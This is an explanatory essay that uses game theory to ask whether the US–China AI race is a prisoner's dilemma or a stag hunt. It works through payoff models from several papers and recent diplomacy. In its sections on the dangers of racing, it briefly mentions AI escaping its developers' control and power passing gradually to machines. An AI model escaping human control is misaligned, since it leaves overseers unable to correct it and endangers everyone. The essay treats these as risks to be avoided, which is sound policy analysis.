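# Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma? Game theory and US–China competition

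## The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and what makes rivals cooperate

The United States and China are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and commentators often call this a race. Many people see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. Others think it is closer to a stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

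Analysts currently use both games to describe the AI race. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to military AI. Root (2026) starts from the same game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Babic and Wong (2026) prefer the stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. The choice matters in practice because a promise of restraint in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is unreliable unless someone enforces it, while in a stag hunt two self-interested governments can keep the promise without an enforcer if each is confident enough that the other will too.

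### The payoffs and the games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the simplest games two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. For a country in an AI race, cooperating might mean pausing a dangerous project or spending enough to make it safe, and defecting might mean rushing ahead. Four letters stand for what one player gets:

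| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R | S |
| **You defect** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A higher payoff means the player prefers that outcome, whether or not the reason is selfish.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

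In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs from best to worst are T, R, P and S, for example T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Defecting then brings 4 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if it defects. Defecting is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although it leaves each player with 2 when both could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at RAND in 1950, before the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind its name, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, so learning that the other side means well gives them no reason to change course.

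Exchanging T and R, so that R = 4 and T = 3, turns the game into a stag hunt. R is now the highest payoff, and P is still higher than S. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A player who expects the other to cooperate should cooperate (for 4 rather than 3), and a player who expects the other to defect should defect (for 2 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one. Some writers call the game an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

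Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes three other games between states that come up in the debate. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, as when two drivers head straight for each other and neither swerves, so each side wants to defect only if the other gives way. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so no agreement to cooperate would benefit both. In harmony, each side does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the rivals failed to act on a shared interest. For the AI race, this means first checking that both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because the choice between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt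 arises only if they do.

The game also depends on which decision is being modeled. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose building them costs 1 and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. Then T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first weakens the retaliation, the decision to use the weapons is plausibly a stag hunt, with payoffs such as 0 for mutual restraint, −2 for striking alone, −4 for a mutual strike and −5 for holding back while the other strikes.

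Babic and Wong also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, but by a different and weaker argument. They say AI models are not "rivalrous", meaning that one user does not prevent another from using them. Anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example. But a game is a stag hunt because of how its payoffs rank, and non-rivalry does not determine that ranking. Even if two countries can run the same model, one of them may still gain more from having a better model alone than from any arrangement with the other, in which case T exceeds R. Babic and Wong argue more convincingly that cooperation would help both countries avoid shared disasters, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. This argument concerns R and P directly, and evidence could support or weaken it.

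### Why competition can lower spending on safety

The fullest general account of what makes AI rivals cooperate is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while working at OpenAI.

Askell and colleagues begin with the reasons any company has to make its products safe. Customers pay less for dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. They think all these incentives work less well in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer and the regulator cannot either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and the damage from a large enough accident could exceed what the company or its insurer can pay. Companies can also usually leave a country whose rules they dislike.

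Competition then makes things worse. When several companies are building similar systems and coming first is worth more than coming second, money and staff time used for testing could have gone into speed. A company that trims its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim theirs. Once they all have, their places are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their systems are riskier. The cuts can go on until winning is barely worth the effort. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues add that a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

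Drug companies also profit from being early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised minimum safety standards to a level most people accept.

A company "cooperates" here if it keeps up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social impact, and it can still compete in everything else. In arguments about the United States and China, "cooperating" often means something much more demanding, such as not building a system at all.

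### The five factors and the trust threshold

To find out when cooperation is the better choice, Askell and colleagues use a table like the one above but write the first player's payoffs R, S, T and P as a, b, c and d. They don't fix the ranking of the payoffs, so the table can represent a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or any of the other games.

Let *p* be the probability that a player assigns to the other side cooperating. Cooperating is the better choice when its expected value is higher:

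*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

Five factors follow from this condition. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper, illustrates most of them with examples from other industries.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose the resources they put into safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse that would hurt everyone |
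| Low exposure | S rises | Electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so they lost little if a rival kept using lead |
| Low advantage | T falls | A firm that ignores the USB standard ends up with connectors that fit few devices |
| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants |

(Readers who check the paper should use the list in its main text. A footnote that restates the factors has b and c the wrong way round.)

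The same condition shows how much trust a player needs. Moving the terms around gives

*p*(R − T) > (1 − *p*)(P − S)

On the left is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, weighted by the chance of meeting one. On the right is what the player loses by cooperating with a defector, weighted in the same way. When R exceeds T and P exceeds S, solving for *p* gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperating is one's own best choice:

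trust threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

At exactly that probability the two choices are equally good, and above it cooperating is better.

In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. A player who sees a 50% chance that the other side will cooperate expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, and so defects, even though mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold to 1/2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies or countries.

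The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related test for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Such a player might treat the other's two choices as equally likely, and should then defect if T + P is greater than R + S. This condition is equivalent to a trust threshold above 1/2. When it holds, game theorists call mutual defection "risk-dominant".

Some payoffs affect the threshold more than others. In this stag hunt, a one-point improvement in any of them (R or S up, T or P down) happens to lower it from 2/3 to 1/2, but larger changes have different effects. Raising R or cutting T by two points lowers the threshold to 2/5. Raising S by two points lowers it to zero, so cooperation no longer requires trust, because a player whose cooperation goes unreturned then does no worse than if it had also defected.

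Trust alone cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With T = 4 and R = 3, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets more by defecting. The payoffs have to change so that R exceeds T. Raising R from 3 to 5 or cutting T from 4 to 2 would produce a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the other side cooperates is above 2/3. Raising only S, to 2.5, produces chicken, in which cooperating is the better choice only if that chance is below 1/3. Askell and colleagues therefore exempt games of this type from their claim that trust helps.

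Askell and colleagues also warn against treating trust and payoffs as separate. If a change makes cooperation more attractive to one company, its rival has more reason to expect cooperation, so *p* also rises. Likewise, if one company visibly loses trust, the other has reason to lose trust too. The researchers therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a single misread action from starting a spiral of distrust.

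### Two details and four strategies

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem broadly enough to include games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Jon Elster had required that each party do better by defecting regardless of what the others do, whereas Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. A stag hunt with too little trust therefore qualifies. In the example above, two companies have a collective action problem if each puts the chance of cooperation at 1/2, but not if each puts it at 4/5, even though the payoffs are the same. Some passages in the paper do fit a prisoner's dilemma, for instance where they write that a race to the bottom has a single equilibrium. But under their definition, showing that AI developers face a collective action problem does not establish that they face a prisoner's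 dilemma.

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, the prospect of future cooperation raises the value of cooperating today (R), and the prospect of retaliation lowers the value of defecting (T). Askell and colleagues note that the repeated game may therefore look more like a stag hunt. They add that very rapid AI progress would weaken this effect, because the race would be closer to a single round.

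They propose four strategies. One is to correct false beliefs about AI development, including the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. Another is joint research on problems such as safety testing, within the limits of competition law. They also want developers to open more of their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small reciprocal steps, so that cheating on any one step gains little. Finally, governments, customers and other companies can reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, for example by giving careful developers early access to new computing hardware.

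Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. It assumes that developing the technology before one's rivals brings at least a moderate benefit, known as a first-mover advantage, though they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. Without that advantage, companies would have much less reason to cut corners. The model also treats cooperation as all or nothing, but a company can invest a little more or less in safety, can neglect it unintentionally, and may be unable to tell whether a competitor is keeping its word. They present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast, and leave open how competition would change if governments led AI development.

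### From companies to states

The five factors also apply fairly easily to states. Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) had listed the same conditions for governments four decades earlier: small losses from being exploited, small gains from exploiting others, large gains from mutual cooperation, large losses from mutual noncooperation, and an expectation that the other side will cooperate.

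Companies, however, have regulators and courts above them. A regulator can forbid a company to skimp on safety or fine it for doing so, and a court can make it pay for the harm. Both reduce T, whether or not the companies trust one another. As Oye stresses, states have no such authority above them and cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Babic and Wong want international institutions for AI with procedures for resolving disputes. Such institutions might reduce suspicion, but on Oye's account no higher authority could compel the United States or China to obey them.

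States can still alter the payoffs. Oye's examples include a government that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces both its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. But such a step can leave the state that takes it more exposed. A country that stations troops on an ally's frontier makes its commitment more believable and also gives the ally more opportunity to exploit it. Similarly, a government that shut down some of its computing capacity to prove its restraint would gain less by breaking an AI agreement, but would be in a worse position if the other side broke it.

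The lack of an enforcer is most harmful in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both governments would break the agreement if they could. In a stag hunt, neither wants to break it if the other complies, but each has to judge what the other wants. Suppose the United States has the stag hunt payoffs above, with a threshold of 2/3, and thinks there is an even chance that China has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. China would certainly defect if it had those payoffs, so the American estimate of the chance that China cooperates cannot exceed 1/2. The United States would then race even though it prefers mutual restraint, and China would do the same if it had stag hunt payoffs and the same doubts about the United States.

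## How much danger turns the race into a stag hunt

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. A country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. In a passage reproduced in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty, and that breaking it would be too easy.

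Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would help with safety. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on controlling its AI, and then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

He gives two reasons a treaty would fail: each side has an incentive to race ahead, and each fears that the other will. Only the incentive makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, because fear alone can also make a treaty fail in a stag hunt.

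Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from firing. With AGI, Ash argued, building the weapon is the same as firing it. If a rival secretly builds AGI and manages to control it, a country cannot respond in time by building its own. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce anyway.

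### Objections that grant most of the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not can dominate them.
- National security and prosperity depend on which country that is.
- Some rival is already racing or soon will be.

They dispute the claims about domination and about rivals, but first they accept all four claims for the sake of argument and contend that racing is still too dangerous. Besides AI that escapes control, they fear misuse by whoever holds it, a preventive war, a build-up of social disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI act as its developers intend, addresses only the risk of escape. Racing also hinders that work, because if AI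 development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous system is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

They argue that to dominate its rival, a country might need to be many steps ahead. A lead that long is hard to keep when the rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. AI systems that rapidly improved their own successors might lengthen the lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

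Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum translate these objections into payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing and T to 3 to reflect the doubts about domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But T now equals R, so if its rival holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back, and if its rival races, it does better by racing, which puts the trust threshold at 100%.

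They subtract the dangers only when both countries race, but a country racing alone can also lose control of its AI. Subtracting 1 more from T for that danger would make the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. Those benefits would have a similar effect by raising R above T.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. They accept that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed rival and that states put their own survival first. If so, the rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if control failed. The AI would probably give a decisive advantage only if its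 abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the AI would have enormous power at home, so winning the race might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

All of this lowers T. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather see both hold back than win the race, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. Their payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a trust threshold of 1/9, or 11%. (This requires reading the second number in each cell of their table as the row player's payoff, since the usual order would make the game harmony.) They infer that even checks on compliance that are far from perfect could be good enough.

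Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The example leaves out war and upheaval at home, so the case for a low threshold depends on how much those dangers add.

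### How large the shared cost must be

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) identify exactly where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

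As an illustration, let A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3. (These numbers are not RAND's.)

| Payoff | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| T | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| P | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* | 50 | 35 |
| S | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* | 34 | 19 |

At a cost of 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 25 it is a stag hunt. The border lies where T equals R:

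(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) = *c*

In this example, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. This is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not, because its chance of coming first rises from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. Abraham and colleagues sometimes summarise their result by comparing the first-mover advantage with the risk. That makes the danger needed for a stag hunt sound larger than it is, since a loss of just over 16 is enough here even though the advantage is 80. Even if accelerating guaranteed victory over a slower rival, a loss above 40 would be enough.

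Even when *c* is above the border value of 16, the countries may still not cooperate. At *c* = 25, a country gains 9 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 16 by cooperating with a defector, so the trust threshold is 16/25. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if the country thinks the other is more than 64% likely to cooperate. The threshold in this model is the border value divided by *c*, so doubling *c* to 50 halves it to 32%.

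The threshold never reaches zero because one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole cost, so holding back while a rival races makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater when both countries accelerate than when only one does. If one accelerating country caused a cost of 25 and two caused 35, the threshold would fall from 64% to 40%.

### How likely loss of control must be

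Officials may find the probability of losing control easier to think about than the size of *c*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* bases a model on that probability. The post was online by early August 2026, and its author is very probably Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer.

If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it, there is a probability *q* that it loses control, which costs both countries D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner again loses control with probability *q*. The payoffs are:

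- R = 0
- T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*D
- P = −*q*D
- S = −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D

The game is a stag hunt when T is below zero, which happens when *q* is greater than W/(W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, *q* has to exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers 9 a conservative figure, because if people lost control, they would no longer decide their own future and would probably die out.

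So Ash's 50% is correct only for someone who thinks catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. Ash also worried about how terrible losing would be. The author replies that how bad losing is never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Within the model that is right, because the border between the two games depends on whether a country would rather build alone or have nobody build, and it doesn't lose to its rival in either case.

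But Ash was worried about a rival that builds in secret. In that case, how bad it is to lose matters a great deal, because a worse defeat raises the trust threshold. The figures below are not in the post but follow from its payoffs, assuming that winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −9.

| Chance of losing control | Threshold if losing costs 1 | Threshold if losing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
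| 5% | None (prisoner's dilemma) | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

At a 12% risk the game is already a stag hunt, but a government would have to be at least 81% confident that its rival will hold back. The table also contradicts Katzke and Futerman's claim that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. At a 20% risk, making defeat three times as bad widens that gap from 1.8 to 2.6 but raises the required trust from 44% to 62%. The required trust falls if the gap widens because racing alone has become more dangerous, but rises if it widens because losing has become worse.

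### Slowing down and not building

In the RAND model, countries cooperate by developing AGI more slowly, and one of them still gets it first, whereas in the post they cooperate by not building superintelligence at all.

This limits the reply to Ash. Under an agreement to go slowly, a country can keep its promise and still lose, so the border does depend on how bad losing is. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place gains something from AGI. If it lost 100, the border in the example above would rise from 16 to 40, and a shared harm of 25 would no longer make the race a stag hunt. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of defeat could therefore consistently reject a slowdown and accept a ban. The ban would still need enough trust, and governments would have to be able to detect a secret project. Katzke and Futerman think governments could, because such a project would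 need enormous data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to remove that need eventually.

A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad. The winner could use the resources of the whole accessible universe for its own ends, and a leader might hope to escape ageing and death. If winning were twice as good as losing control is bad, the border would be at 67%, and Ash would be right. The author replies that most government leaders are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be.

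A related game, deadlock, is worse for cooperation because both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Leaders may have this preference if they value victory more than they fear defeat and think loss of control very unlikely. With payoffs of 1 for winning, −0.5 for losing and −9 for loss of control, deadlock occurs when the risk of losing control is below about 3%.

### What the two governments believe

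These models can show what a government should do given its beliefs, but its behaviour is weak evidence of what it believes. Two countries may race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they distrust each other in a stag hunt, or because they are wrong about their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the situation to a group of chess champions playing aggressively, which looks like a tournament but may not be one.

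The US government describes AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they point out that his government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on beating China to AGI would be unlikely to do that.

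The evidence that China is racing to AGI is weaker. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was, and he thinks people and organisations linked to the United States created nearly all of the story. Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" in October 2026 that the two countries were racing, though they cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI* and rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so this is not independent confirmation. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, but it weakens the assumption that China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that American racing could make that assumption come true.

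At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping called for safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi's words suggest that he sees a danger, but he gave up little by saying them, and they do not show how he weighs that danger against the benefits of winning the race. China's existing rules are not much help in judging this either. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes them as strict laws on content and data, which a government might want even if it had no fear of losing control of AI.

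### What the companies say

The heads of the leading American AI companies speak more openly about catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put its probability at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". The paper argues from such statements that cooperation with China should be possible given what the executives themselves believe. At a risk of 10%, whether it is depends heavily on how bad they think catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 10% is exactly the border and the trust threshold is 100%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 9%.

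Some of these companies' employees and leaders now want to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so his proposal is closer to cooperation as defined in the RAND model than as defined in the LessWrong post.

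Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Conversely, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others accuse the industry of exaggerating the threat from China to avoid regulation. Both charges could be true, of different companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, wrote in August that he wanted to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Either suspicion gives officials a reason to discount what the companies say about the danger, even though the companies know the technology best.

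### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Altman thinks an agreement between the two countries could fit on one page, but the governments have moved slowly. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), they held no official talks on AI between 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. American officials hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's visit in September, but after repeated delays the governments combined AI and trade in one meeting.

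Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the September summit produced a plan for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to show either side whether the other was holding back.

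In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it while racing to superintelligence.

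## Unequal rivals, repeated choices and hidden progress

The models so far leave out three features of the competition between the United States and China: one side is usually ahead, both can change course later, and each sees only part of what the other is doing.

### A leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two countries in which one starts ahead. Each country either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and one of them then builds it. A winner that paused is certain to keep control, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing it, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C.

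If both countries make the same choice, a country with a lead of Δ wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing while the other country pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's lead. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formula, so σ only makes the contest more random. At σ = 0.1, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

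The model has four outcomes. In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races. The table shows which one occurs when W = 1 and σ = 0.1. (Its entries, and the figures in the rest of this subsection, are calculations from the paper's formulas.)

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal rivals | One country leads by 0.2 |
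|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Let *q* be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let C be the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause too when C is above 5.18(1 − *q*) − 1. If its rival races, pausing is best when C is above 19.73(1 − *q*) − 1. For equal rivals *q* is 0.5, so the game is a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6. The trust threshold is 79% when C is 2 and 20% when C is 5.

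With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. At a cost of 2, the leader does best to pause even if the follower races, because it still wins 62% of the time and does not itself risk losing control. The follower does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

Diplomacy that builds trust would not help here, since the follower already expects the leader to pause. Sharing the benefits might help, because the follower would pause too if losing safely were worth 0.35 to it instead of nothing. A lead can also make restraint easier. At a cost of 5, equal rivals still need to trust each other to pause, but a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause as well.

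These results depend on what "pausing" means. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper presents its result as a case for a moratorium. But when both countries pause in the model, one still builds superintelligence and gets the full benefit. The model therefore describes safer development better than a ban. A leader that pauses in the model keeps most of its chance of winning, which it would give up under a ban.

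### Choosing again each round

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will defect in that round, so neither loses anything by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

AGI weakens that threat. In the repeated version of RAND's model, Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, *h*, and that its arrival ends the game. A country that accelerates may get AGI in the same round, before its rival can respond. If AGI does not arrive, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and choose again.

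Suppose both countries develop at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. In the earlier example, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 16 and a shared loss of 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose once. If interim returns are the same at either pace, the country that accelerates first gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 16*h*. The loss of 10 is certain, because AGI will now eventually arrive under acceleration. Restraint is therefore stable when 16*h* is less than 10, which means *h* must be below 62.5%. At *h* = 10%, accelerating brings an expected gain of 1.6 and a loss of 10. At 80%, the expected gain rises to 12.8, which exceeds the loss, so the threat of permanent acceleration no longer deters either country.

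Interim returns can encourage restraint if two countries earn more by both developing slowly than by both racing. If AGI is far off, these returns accumulate over many rounds, and this comparison becomes the most important factor. Slow development might earn more if hasty products caused accidents and a public backlash, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention. If faster development earns more, interim returns discourage restraint.

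The model probably overstates how well retaliation would work. It assumes that accelerating changes which country gets AGI but not when AGI arrives. If accelerating also brought AGI closer, a country that broke an agreement would face fewer rounds of punishment. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that *h* might rise as research accumulates, in which case an agreement that held while AGI was distant could fail just before AGI arrived.

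### Pacing and racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race without rounds between two profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm sees how capable its rival's AI is and can change its own speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

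There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it generally becomes more likely as the gap between capability and safety grows. A pause does not remove this danger until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would leave the value of permanent racing unchanged. They compare racing, in which firms advance at full speed forever, with pacing, in which firms that start level with each other and with safety advance only as fast as safety does.

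| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less by keeping to a safe pace. (These are equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. "Pacing only" means that pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.)

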